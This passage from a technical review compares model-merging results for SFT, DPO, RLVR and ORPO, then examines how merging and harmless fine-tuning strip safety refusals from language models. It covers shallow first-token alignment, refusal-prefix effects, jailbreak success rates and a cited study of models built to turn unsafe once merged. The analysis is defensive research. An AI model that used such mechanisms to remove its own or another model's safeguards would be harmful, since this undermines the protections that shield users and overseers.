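Interference is 11 to 35 times lower for DPO. Much of that gap may again be due to scale, since only the DPO vectors include the factor β. At the common setting of β = 0.1, this alone would make DPO's figures ten times smaller. Cosine similarity, which ignores scale, would have avoided the problem.

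The interference values are also all positive, which means training on helpfulness improves the objective on the second dataset. This is natural for SFT, since learning to imitate one set of chat replies makes other chat replies more likely. Any such effect violates strict disentanglement, but a developer might welcome it.

The overlap figures don't depend on β, and they support a real difference between the methods. However, DPO's lists of most active weights are far from separate. They overlap by 11% to 25%, whereas two random lists would overlap by about 0.5%.

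The more direct test was to merge trained models. Sasaki and Sato trained GPT-2 Medium on each task, added the two updates, and chose α between 0 and 2 on validation data. The table shows how far each task's score fell compared with the model trained on that task alone:

| Tasks merged | Score measured | Fall with SFT | Fall with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| helpfulness and harmlessness | helpfulness | 0.110 | 0.027 |
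| helpfulness and harmlessness | harmlessness | 0.102 | 0.026 |
| helpfulness and UltraFeedback | helpfulness | 0.096 | 0.036 |
| helpfulness and UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 0.030 | 0.014 |

DPO did better every time, but its advantage was only two- to fourfold. On the first pair of tasks, the interference measure had suggested a seventeenfold advantage for the same model. Sasaki and Sato note that merged performance depends on more than shared weights.

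The paper doesn't define its helpfulness score. Merging lowered the score from 0.631 to 0.521 for the SFT model and from 0.668 to 0.641 for the DPO model. If the score is the share of preference pairs ranked correctly, chance is 0.5, so the SFT model fell almost to chance. SFT would then be a weak baseline, because it never trains a model to rank one response above another. The two methods' updates may also have differed greatly in size.

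### The size of the updates

A small update is easier to merge whether or not it is sparse. Song and Zheng give a standard bound on the loss of an averaged model:

loss of average ≤ average of the two losses + (c/8) × |θ_A − θ_B|²

The constant c is an upper limit on the curvature of the loss. The bound depends on the distance between the models, not on how many weights differ. Changing one weight by 0.3 gives the same squared distance, 0.09, as changing 900 weights by 0.01 each.

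The SFT updates that Shiromani measured were more than a hundred times as long as the DPO updates, relative to the weights. If two SFT updates are each 150 times as long as two DPO updates and point in similarly unrelated directions, the last term is 22,500 times as large for the same c. DPO models could therefore merge better than SFT models even if DPO changed every weight.

The bound limits the damage from merging, but it doesn't guarantee that the merged model keeps each model's skills. Suppose model A has a loss of 1.0 on its own task and model B has a loss of 1.4 on that task. A merged model with the average loss, 1.2, has lost half of A's advantage over B, just as averaging halves each update in the four-weight example.

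Differences in the size of weight changes also make it harder to merge models from different kinds of training. *Decouple before Integration* (2026) reports that SFT and RLVR task vectors differ in size by a factor of about 30, and that TIES and DARE are unreliable for combining them. The same problem should arise with SFT and DPO, because TIES chooses each parameter's sign by total magnitude, and SFT's much larger changes would almost always outweigh DPO's where the two disagree.

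### RLVR models that merged badly

Wu and colleagues expected sparse RLVR updates to merge easily and found the opposite, which they call the "sparsity curse". They merged published models in pairs. Their larger models all started from Qwen2.5-Math 7B. The table compares an RLVR pair, Qwen-2.5-7B-MATH-RL and Oat-Zero, with an SFT pair, Aryabhata and Satori-SFT, on GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark:

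| | RLVR, GSM8K | RLVR, MATH | SFT, GSM8K | SFT, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 86.0% | 71.5% | 86.0% | 71.5% |
| Two models before merging | 87.3%, 90.8% | 72.5%, 80.1% | 86.8%, 86.2% | 71.5%, 45.5% |
| Averaging | 82.4% | 63.0% | 94.2% | 71.9% |
| Task arithmetic | 78.7% | 54.3% | 92.0% | 71.3% |
| TIES | 74.9% | 55.0% | 90.9% | 71.1% |
| DARE | 83.2% | 63.4% | 95.5% | 72.3% |

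The merged RLVR models did worse than both of their parents and the model that both parents started from. The SFT merges beat both parents on GSM8K, but on MATH they scored about the same as the starting model. Wu and colleagues report a gain on MATH because they compare each merge with its parents' average score, which Satori-SFT's 45.5% pulls down.

The contrast was weaker among models with 1.5 billion weights. Compared with the parents' mean scores, averaging two SFT models raised GSM8K by 1.8 points but lowered MATH by 3.7, while task arithmetic lowered GSM8K by 8.1 points and MATH by 14.4. Two different RLVR pairs have identical scores after averaging, 55.64% on GSM8K and 47.34% on MATH, which may be a copying error.

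Merging a mathematics model with a programming model also failed. DeepScaleR and DeepCoder solved 32.9% and 36.6% of the problems in the programming benchmark HumanEval, but the model made by averaging their weights solved 15.2%. Before merging, DeepCoder scored 57.3% on MATH but 4.8% on the easier GSM8K. This gap suggests that some scores depend on the format of the answers as well as the model's ability.

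### Why the RLVR merges may have failed

Wu and colleagues propose that separate RLVR runs find different shortcuts to correct answers. In two pairs of mathematics models, they found that the updates in each layer were nearly orthogonal, with cosine similarities close to zero. They also recorded activations on GSM8K prompts and reduced them to two dimensions. The merged SFT model lay in a well-populated band between the two models it was made from, while the merged RLVR model lay in a region where activations were less stable. The two dimensions retain only 67% of the variation, and this comparison uses only one pair of each kind.

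Orthogonality can't be the whole explanation. If two updates are orthogonal, adding one doesn't change how far the model has moved along the other. Averaging would halve both updates, which could make the merged model weaker than its parents but not worse than the starting model. Something else must make the combination harmful, such as sharp curvature or later layers that depend on changes in earlier ones. Averaging a single RLVR model with its own starting model would help to separate these explanations, because no second skill could interfere.

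Conflicting weight changes don't explain the programming result either. Only 1.9% of all weights moved in opposite directions in DeepScaleR and DeepCoder, about a tenth of the weights that changed in both. If the directions were unrelated, about half of the weights that changed in both would have moved in opposite directions.

SAR-Merging, the fix Wu and colleagues propose, still focuses on conflicts, where the two updates change a weight in opposite directions. For these weights, it keeps the change from the model that is more sensitive to the weight, with sensitivity measured as the average squared gradient of the log-probability of validation answers. Elsewhere, it adds the two updates. It then applies DARE's random dropping and rescaling to the smaller changes among the weights that only one model changed.

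For the 7B pair in the table, SAR-Merging raised the merged model's scores to 86.6% on GSM8K and 70.8% on MATH. Without the sensitivity rule, the MATH score was 63.5%. However, SAR-Merging's MATH scores across all three 7B RLVR pairs were between 68.5% and 70.8%, still below the starting model's. It recovered most of the performance lost in merging these pairs, but did not combine the parents' skills. It did better with the mathematics and programming models, raising the HumanEval score to 30.9%.

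### RLVR merges that worked

A more controlled study found that reinforcement learning makes merging easier. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough is as good as a feast*, trained their own specialists from Llama 3.1 8B instead of collecting finished models. For each of five tasks (mathematics, programming, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking), they trained one model with SFT and one with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm often used for RLVR. They then merged specialists in pairs and tested how well each original skill survived:

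| Merging method | SFT, average score | GRPO, average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 72.2 |
| Averaging | 47.9 | 60.1 |
| Task arithmetic | 50.6 | 66.2 |
| TIES | 49.9 | 67.1 |
| DARE with TIES | 50.0 | 67.1 |

The published table gives 61.5 for SFT before merging, but the five task scores it lists for SFT average 65.1, so SFT loses more from merging than the paper states. When merged with TIES, the SFT models lost 15 points and the GRPO models lost 5. The GRPO models also lost less than the SFT models in further tests on three tasks with Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 24B.

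Ren and colleagues attribute this mainly to smaller updates. For mathematics, the SFT update had a length of 6.50, compared with 0.78 for GRPO. SFT on the model's own correct answers gave an update of length 2.36, so the source of the data accounts for part of the difference. Direction also mattered, since moving an SFT model towards its merging partner damaged its skill, but moving it the same distance in a random direction did little harm.

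They name two further causes that could also apply to DPO. Reinforcement learning makes smaller updates once rewards stop varying, and DPO similarly gives less weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Both methods also learn from bad responses. When Ren and colleagues removed the bad responses from GRPO training, the models lost more performance when merged.

These results contradict the idea that sparse updates generally make merging worse. Differences in study design probably explain much of the disagreement. Ren and colleagues used one training recipe and merged models with different skills. Wu and colleagues merged models from different developers, mostly for the same skill, and they acknowledge that matched SFT and RLVR models are hard to find. Their result is still a reason for caution when merging published models, which rarely share a recipe.

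McClendon's experiment shows that nearly orthogonal updates are not necessarily fragile. He used RLVR to train two copies of Qwen3 8B on easier and harder tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model operates simulated apps. He trained small matrices added to each model, then folded them into its weights. The two updates shared about 65% of their changed weights, partly because both runs added matrices in the same places. The updates had a cosine similarity of 0.06 to 0.10, and their signs agreed on 51.9% of the shared weights, close to chance.

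The merged models nevertheless completed 14.3% and 15.5% of the test tasks, compared with 12.5% and 13.7% for the specialists and 6.6% for the starting model. With only 168 test tasks, the differences between the merged models and the specialists are too small to distinguish from chance.

Merging methods that use sparsity haven't shown a clear advantage. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) studied reinforcement-learning agents for coding, tool use and long-context memory. Its method, RAM, separates the weights that several agents changed from those that only one changed, then averages the shared changes and can amplify the unique ones. McClendon found no reliable difference between RAM and TIES. In Wu and colleagues' tests on 7B models, RAM usually did no better than plain averaging.

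### Preference vectors

The best evidence on larger DPO models comes from Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*. They worked with Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. For each preference they trained one model with DPO on the normal pairs and another with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. The preference vector is the difference between the two:

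φ_helpful = θ_helpful − θ_unhelpful

merged = θ₀ + η₁φ_helpful + η₂φ_harmless

The coefficients η₁ and η₂ let a developer strengthen or weaken each preference without retraining. On Llama 3.1 8B with both set to 1, the merged model scored 2.00 for helpfulness and 3.25 for harmlessness, according to separate scoring models. A single DPO model trained on combined labels that put harmlessness first scored 0.72 and −0.45. Ordinary task arithmetic, which adds the two normal DPO updates without the swapped models, also beat the single DPO model, with scores of 1.45 and 1.27.

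Part of the further gain from the swapped models may come from a larger update. The normal and swapped updates had a cosine similarity of about −0.7 on this model. If they were equally long, subtracting one from the other would give a vector about 1.8 times as long as either. A fairer comparison would scale up the normal updates by the same factor.

Liang and colleagues also added vectors for counselling and honesty to Llama 3.2 3B:

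| Vectors added | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Counselling | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
| helpfulness, harmlessness | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
| the same and counselling | 1.04 | 2.91 | 6.49 | −1.86 |
| the same and honesty | 2.27 | 3.37 | −2.60 | 0.35 |
| all four | 1.01 | 2.67 | 6.10 | −0.07 |

Every score was better with all four vectors than with none, but the helpfulness and harmlessness scores were lower than when only the vectors for those two qualities were added. A measure of overlap between the vectors' main directions rose from 0.41 for two vectors to 2.33 for four. DPO updates therefore interfere with each other, though not enough here to cancel the benefits.

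The merges worked even though the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors were not orthogonal. Their cosine similarity was 0.34 to 0.40, which Liang and colleagues attribute to partial agreement between the two goals. Non-interference therefore does not explain why the merges worked, and some of what the updates shared may have helped both preferences.

Preference vectors from DPO runs with different random seeds were also very consistent, with cosine similarities of at least 0.979. When Liang and colleagues used PPO on Llama 3.1 8B, the preference vectors had similarities of only 0.21 to 0.26, although the individual PPO updates agreed much better, at 0.87 to 0.93. The idea that each run finds its own shortcut therefore fits DPO poorly, at least when the data and recipe stay the same. Models from different developers could still diverge.

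None of these tests shows whether DPO models trained on mathematics or programming would merge well. A scoring model can give partial credit to a slightly worse chat reply, but a single wrong step can invalidate a proof or break a program. Merging DPO models trained on such tasks would show whether the RLVR failure also occurs with DPO.

### Merging models or mixing data

The practical alternative to merging is to train one model on all the data. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches for combining safety with general ability in several languages. Relative to mixing the data, merging with SLERP reduced harmful output by 3.1% and improved general performance by 7.0%. Linear merging gave the largest gain in general performance, 8.6%, and TIES gave the largest reduction in harm, 10.4%.

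Merging DPO models with TIES reduced harm the most, but general performance fell by 7.4%. So a merge can preserve one goal at the expense of another, even with a method designed to resolve conflicts. A 2025 paper by Yang, Jin and colleagues, which has the same main title, covers merging models for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Sasaki and Sato cite both papers as evidence that merging preference-trained models can match or beat mixing their training data.

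Results from reinforcement learning are less consistent. McClendon's jointly trained model completed 16.1% of the AppWorld tasks, which was not significantly different from the merged models' scores. On a finer measure, the average share of checks passed per task, the jointly trained model scored 0.54 and the merged models 0.45 and 0.46, a statistically significant difference. McClendon cautions against drawing strong conclusions from this because he trained each model only once.

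*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a case where joint training was worse. The developers needed a company assistant that could follow instructions, call software functions and handle general requests. When they used GRPO to train for several of these goals together, the model followed instructions less strictly. They instead trained three specialist models and merged them in two stages with SLERP.

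### Merging ORPO models

No published study appears to compare merged ORPO models with merged DPO or SFT models under matched conditions. The sparse updates in the two Mistral-ORPO models aren't enough to show whether ORPO models merge better, because sparsity doesn't reliably predict how well models merge.

ORPO does raise a problem of its own. Two DPO models can start from the same SFT model, which already knows how to chat. Two ORPO models start from a pretrained model, so each update must contain general chat training, s, as well as its own preferences, a or b:

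added: (s + a) + (s + b) = 2s + a + b

averaged: s + a/2 + b/2

Adding the two updates in full doubles the effect of the chat training, while averaging them keeps that effect at full strength but halves the effect of each set of preferences. Real updates won't separate this neatly into chat training and preferences, but a fair experiment would have to tune α separately for ORPO and DPO. It would also need to use the same pretrained model and preference data for both, with updates of similar size, to show whether the training objective caused any difference in merging.

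## What happens to safety after merging and further fine-tuning

Developers often merge or fine-tune a model after its safety training, and either step can make the model answer requests that it used to refuse. Three claims about sparse safety updates are easy to confuse here, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim about a sparse safety update | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| It leaves unsafe abilities in place. | The abilities return without training that could teach them, and they return more readily than after a dense safety update. |
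| Later training easily undoes it. | The same later training removes more refusals than it does from an equally safe model with a dense safety update. |
| Developers can easily preserve it. | Protecting the changed weights preserves refusals, and protecting an equal number of random weights doesn't. |

Counting changed weights doesn't provide this evidence. A safety update could also be both easy to undo and easy to preserve. DPO changed 24% of the stored weights in Tülu 3 8B, so a developer could save those values in a fairly small file and copy them back after other training overwrote them. The same method works for a dense update, but the file is larger. In both cases, copying the values back erases whatever the later training stored in those weights.

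### Blending a chat model with its base model

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, merged finished chat models with their pretrained versions to reduce overconfidence, which post-training had made much worse. They also tested safety with ToxiGen, which measures how safely a model handles toxic language (higher scores are better), and WMDP, which measures hazardous knowledge (lower scores are safer).

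| Weight given to the chat model | Gemma 3 12B, ToxiGen | Gemma 3 12B, WMDP | Qwen2.5 7B, ToxiGen | Qwen2.5 7B, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 100% (chat model) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Blending in 10% of the base model removed 65% of Gemma's ToxiGen gain from post-training and all of Qwen's. A developer who checked only other benchmarks would have missed this loss. Gemma's 90% SLERP blend scored almost as well as the chat model on instruction following (76.2% against 77.1%) and better on MMLU-Pro (41.4% against 39.8%).

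The nearly flat WMDP scores are evidence that post-training left hazardous knowledge in place. They are consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding that toxic vectors remained in GPT-2 after DPO. But they are not evidence that sparsity is the reason, because these chat models had gone through all of their developers' post-training, not just a sparse DPO stage.

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, all nine Qwen blends scored below their base model on ToxiGen, by up to 2.5 points, and all nine Gemma blends showed slightly more hazardous knowledge than their base model. These results don't quite support the researchers' argument that a blend is always at least as safe as its base model, which is already public.

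Neither test measures refusals directly. In the evaluation software used, the usual ToxiGen task has the model judge whether a statement is hateful. Gemma's score stays within 0.1 points of 43.2 from the base model to the half-and-half blend, as it would if those models gave the same answer to every question. The sweep therefore shows that safety-related behaviour can disappear abruptly, but not how many harmful requests the blends would have answered.

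### Merges that kept or improved safety

Other merges have preserved safety. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tested merges of all ten possible pairs of five models fine-tuned from Llama 2 for different tasks. When asked plainly for harmful content, the merged models almost never complied.

The difference probably lies in what the parents share. Averaging two fine-tuned copies of a safe model keeps the whole safety update, just as averaging two ORPO models keeps their shared chat training. Suppose instead that a developer averages one copy with the original base model, whose update is zero. If s is the safety update and a is the update from later fine-tuning, the result is

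((s + a) + 0) / 2 = s/2 + a/2

which halves the safety update. A parent whose fine-tuning has removed its safety would dilute the update in the same way. Hammoud and colleagues gave this warning in a 2024 paper, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, which found that a single poorly aligned model can make the merged model unsafe. The arithmetic understates the risk if behaviour changes faster than the weights do, as it did in the Gemma blends.

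Merging can also add safety that the starting model lacked. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, began with SFT models that often complied with harmful requests. They compared training for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness one after another with merging a specialist for each. "Soups" averages the specialists' weights, while TSV-M and KnOTS first analyse the main directions of the updates to reduce conflicts. The table gives the share of harmless responses when the helpfulness data came from HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset:

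| Starting model | Before | DPO in sequence | Soups | TSV-M | KnOTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 SFT | 46.7% | 51.9% | 56.9% | 78.1% | 87.1% |
| Mistral 7B SFT | 20.2% | 39.2% | 54.0% | 73.3% | 75.3% |

Every merge was safer than both the starting model and models trained in sequence. Plain averaging helped Llama least, which is consistent with dilution, since only one of the three specialists was trained for harmlessness. A Llama model trained with DPO on safety data alone reached 90.4% on safety, but its answers won only 35.9% of helpfulness comparisons, against 50% for the starting model.

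Whether a merge improves safety therefore depends partly on how safe the models were beforehand. Huang and colleagues added a safety specialist to models that were not very safe, while Hu and colleagues added an untrained model to models that were already safe. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) also shows that an attacker can prepare models that behave safely on their own but become unsafe when merged.

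### Why harmless data weakens refusals

Ordinary fine-tuning data pair requests with helpful answers and contain no refusals. SFT on such data makes the model more likely to begin its response by answering and less likely to begin in other ways, including with "I cannot". Because the model uses the same weights for all prompts, this change can carry over to harmful requests.

Suppose a model starts its response with a refusal for 98% of harmful requests. The log-odds of refusing are then log(0.98/0.02), or 3.9. If later training lowers those log-odds by 5, the model refuses only 25% of the time, even if no training example contained anything harmful.

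Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured this effect on 330 harmful instructions. Llama 2 7B Chat answered 1.5% of them unsafely before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised this to 23.4% with dialogue summaries, 15.4% with database queries and 3.3% with mathematics problems. Gemma 1.1 7B stayed below 3% in all three cases, so harmless data doesn't always have this effect.

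*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. Fine-tuning all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 harmless examples raised its rate of unsafe answers from 6.2% to 75.4%. Extra safety training on about 10,000 refusals reduced the starting rate to zero, but the same fine-tuning still raised it to 59.6%. The paper also reports that safety collapsed in a model whose safety training used DPO.

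In these runs, the Instruct model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, so the training damaged more than refusals. When Guo and colleagues trained small added matrices instead of all the weights, the rate of unsafe answers was only 2.4% after 100 examples but reached 44.8% after 5,000. Limiting the update therefore delayed the loss of safety but did not prevent it.

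According to an earlier explanation, safety declines because of a minority of fine-tuning examples whose gradients oppose those of safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing 100 examples with as little of this conflict as possible. Choosing them by one measure of conflict lowered the rate of unsafe answers from 76.2% to 52.7% in the Instruct model, but choosing them by another raised it from 63.4% to 70.6% in the model with the most safety training. Conflicting examples can make the problem worse, but removing them doesn't reliably fix it.

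Preference training can weaken refusals too. When Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3 with DPO for helpfulness alone, the share of harmless responses fell from 46.7% to 30.0%. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that models refused less often after DPO than after SFT, though the drop was smaller when late pretraining had included safety data.

### Safety in the first few tokens

Safety training mostly changes the start of a response, which is partly why later training can remove refusals quickly. Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between Llama 2 and Gemma chat models and their base models at each token of harmful answers. It was far higher over the first few tokens than later on.

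The opening matters so much because a model that has begun a refusal tends to continue it. The Llama 2 base model, which has had no safety training, answered 68.6% of the harmful instructions unsafely. When Qi and colleagues started its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. Safety training can therefore make unsafe answers rare just by making such openings likely.

DPO's loss permits the same shortcut. The probability of a harmful response h is

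π(h | x) = π(first token | x) × π(remaining tokens | x, first token)

If training lowers the probability of the rejected response's first token from 0.6 to 0.001, the whole response becomes 600 times less likely and its log-probability falls by 6.4. If β = 0.1 and the chosen response's probability doesn't change, this reduces the DPO loss from 0.693 to about 0.42, even if the model would still write the rest of the harmful answer after that token. The loss uses only the total log-probability of each response, so the position of the change within the response doesn't affect it.

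*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly DPO suppressed each token of unsafe responses and found that suppression weakened after the opening. Training in stages roughly tripled total suppression and raised the average between tokens 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. This gain came from a different training schedule, not a denser update, so DPO doesn't necessarily produce shallow safety.

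### What remains when refusals disappear

A model that has stopped refusing may still represent a request as harmful. Guo and colleagues applied the output layer to the residual stream after each layer to see which tokens scored highest at that point. After fine-tuning, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores of words that begin a compliant answer rose more.

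Copying the safe model's final-layer activations into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This is weak evidence that the final layer caused the loss of that preference, because the test would have worked almost as well wherever in the network the change had begun. The same limitation applies to the steering-vector subtraction by Raina and colleagues.

Their measurements of the weights raise a similar problem. They estimated sharpness, which is how strongly the log-probability of a refusal responds to weight changes in the most sensitive direction. In the last layer's MLP, fine-tuning increased sharpness 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science answers. Guo and colleagues see this increase as the mechanism behind the collapse, but it could also be a consequence, since gradients grow when a response becomes less likely. In a choice between two tokens,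 lowering the preferred token's probability from 0.99 to 0.9 makes its squared gradient 100 times as large.

After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring unsafe answers back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000, 50 were enough. Starting each response with a refusal phrase, without any retraining, reduced the rate of unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with the most safety training. Guo and colleagues conclude that safety-relevant representations survive. The refusal-phrase result doesn't establish this, because the same method worked on Qi and colleagues' base models, which had no safety training to preserve.

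*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) provides more direct evidence. Its method attaches a linear probe to the model's activations and refuses when the probe detects harm. After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning on Gemma 2 9B, the model's own refusals had mostly disappeared, but the probe-based method still refused more than 99% of the time, even after 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The model therefore still distinguished harmful text from harmless text. It may have learned that distinction in pretraining, so this result doesn't show that the original safety update survived either.

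### Comparing SFT, DPO and ORPO

A direct test of durability would be to train copies of one model on the same safety data, one each with SFT, DPO and ORPO, until they were equally safe, and then fine-tune them all in the same way. No published study appears to have done this for all three methods, though some have looked at related questions.

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, took chat models that were already safe and varied the loss used for later fine-tuning. They then measured how often jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusals, succeeded. The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct across different amounts of training, with 95% confidence intervals:

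| Later training | School mathematics | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 ± 1.2% | 11.9 ± 1.8% | 12.3 ± 1.9% | 12.4 ± 1.7% |
| DPO | 9.1 ± 1.3% | 10.9 ± 1.7% | 12.3 ± 1.8% | 11.6 ± 1.7% |
| ORPO | 6.8 ± 1.0% | 11.5 ± 1.7% | 11.9 ± 1.8% | 11.5 ± 1.7% |

ORPO did best on mathematics, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that its advantage grew with more training. In the other three subjects, the averages are too close to rank the methods. The training data also weren't fully matched, because the rejected responses for DPO and ORPO included unsafe answers. This gave both methods safety training that SFT lacked, which could explain ORPO's lead over SFT but not its lead over DPO.

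The losses used are also uncertain. The paper's formula for DPO leaves out the reference model, and its formula for ORPO uses log-probabilities instead of odds. If the code matched the formulas, the experiment compared a plain preference loss with the same loss plus an SFT term. The result would still suggest that the SFT term helped.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used SFT and ORPO for the safety training itself, starting from pretrained models. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded on StrongREJECT, which includes several kinds of jailbreak, and the share of harmless requests that the models wrongly refused:

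| Model | Harmful, SFT | Harmful, ORPO | Wrongly refused, SFT | Wrongly refused, ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.3% | 1.2% | 59.6% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.0% | 0.0% | 36.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.4% | 3.8% | 62.4% | 32.0% |

ORPO did better on both measures, so its extra safety didn't come from refusing everything. But its training set had 11,179 prompts from a safety dataset, while SFT's had 4,000 such prompts and 16,000 ordinary instructions. The amount of safety data could explain much of the gap.

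Nguyen and colleagues also traced which attention heads and MLPs caused refusals. In Llama, one attention head had the largest effect after SFT, while ORPO spread the effect over many MLPs. In Gemma, both methods spread the effect widely. A spread-out mechanism might be harder to disrupt by accident, but Nguyen and colleagues did no further fine-tuning to test this.

A model that reliably refuses unsafe requests similar to its training data may not do so on unfamiliar data. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025), ORPO's safety score fell from 0.94 on data like its training set to 0.73 on unfamiliar data, where DPO scored about 0.91. This result concerns generalisation, not later fine-tuning, but it is a reason not to assume that ORPO is generally safer.

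### Protecting safety during later training

The simplest protection is to mix some safety examples into the fine-tuning data. Another is to limit how far training can change the opening of a response. Qi and colleagues did this with a loss for each token t:

−(2/β_t) × log σ(β_t × log [π_θ(y_t | x, earlier tokens) / π_safe(y_t | x, earlier tokens)])

Here π_safe is a frozen copy of the safe model, used like the reference model in DPO. At the start, each token's gradient is the same as in SFT. As a token becomes more likely than it was under the safe model, its gradient shrinks, and a larger β_t makes it shrink faster. When a token has become e times as likely, its gradient is multiplied by 0.24 if β_t = 2, but by 0.95 if β_t = 0.1. Qi and colleagues set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

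With this loss, Llama 2's rate of unsafe answers after fine-tuning was 3.2% for summaries, 3.2% for database queries and 2.0% for mathematics. The models learned the first two tasks almost as well as under SFT, but scored 37.4% on mathematics, compared with 41.7% under SFT.

Developers can also make safety training deeper before anyone fine-tunes the model. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 256 examples in which a response begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. This training cut unsafe continuations from 42.1% to 2.8% when the model was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer. The model also lost less safety when it was later fine-tuned on harmless data. But *Any-Depth Alignment* found that fine-tuning Gemma 2 9B on harmless data quickly removed the deeper safety training it tested.

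*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses the reinforcement learning stage to prepare models for later training. After SFT on general instructions, its models refused more harmful requests than models trained with ordinary GRPO, and learned the new data about as well.

### Restoring safety and testing the merge

If fine-tuning has already weakened a model, a developer can add a safety update back:

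θ_repaired = θ_fine-tuned + γ × (θ_safe − θ_unsafe)

The coefficient γ sets the strength. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) describes this method, called RESTA, and a variant that merges in a safety adapter during fine-tuning. The term in brackets resembles the preference vectors that Liang and colleagues built from normal and swapped DPO runs.

Too large a γ can make the model refuse harmless requests. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) found that ordinary merging methods did not resolve this conflict between improving safety and avoiding over-refusal. More selective methods are meant to change less of the model. For example, SafeMERGE, which Song and Zheng survey, blends in a safe model's weights only in layers where fine-tuning has moved away from the safety update.

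*LoX* (2025) strengthens a safety update along the few directions that account for most of it before later fine-tuning begins, rather than protecting particular layers. A DPO update can have a few such dominant directions even when it is nearly full rank.

The merged or fine-tuned model itself still needs testing after any of these methods. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* cites evidence that small changes in the fine-tuning set-up can noticeably shift safety scores, so results from a similar model are a poor substitute. The test should use the file that users will receive, since saving a merge in bfloat16 can erase or enlarge small weight changes. It should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would pass.

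Even if a model gives no unsafe answers to 330 harmful prompts, its true rate of unsafe answers on similar prompts could be as high as about 0.9%, at the 95% confidence level.

### What changed weights can tell an auditor

An auditor with a model's files from before and after fine-tuning can list the weights that changed. The overlap between these weights and the ones that safety training had changed is probably a misleading measure of how much fine-tuning damaged the model's safety, although no published study appears to have tested this.

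The list of changed weights depends on the number format and the threshold, and so does their count. In bfloat16, the list over-represents small weights and omits small changes to large weights. In 32-bit files from the same run, nearly every weight might show a change.

Overlap is also hard to interpret because SFT usually changes nearly all stored weights. A later SFT stage would therefore alter almost every weight that safety training had changed, whether or not the model still refused harmful requests.

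Even an accurate list leaves out the direction of each change. Suppose safety training changed two weights by s = (0.3, 0.1). One later run changes them by (−0.3, 0) and another by (0.3, 0). Both runs produce the same list, which contains only the first weight. But if u is the later change, the share of the safety update that remains along its original direction is

[(s + u) · s] / |s|²

which is 10% after the first run and 190% after the second.

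*LoX* offers some evidence for measuring directions instead. It tracked how much of a model's total update lay along the main safety directions, before and after fine-tuning on mathematics problems. Models that kept more of this share lost less safety. The rate of unsafe answers after fine-tuning also fell with more safety training, from 33% with 22,500 safety examples to 15% with 65,600. These are correlations in a small set of models, and the measurement requires the weights from before safety training, which an outside auditor may not have.

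Exact file comparisons are more useful for narrower questions, such as whether a developer froze the layers it claimed to freeze, or whether a model described as unmodified matches the original. Earlier safety results still apply if every weight is identical and the system prompt and other settings are also the same.
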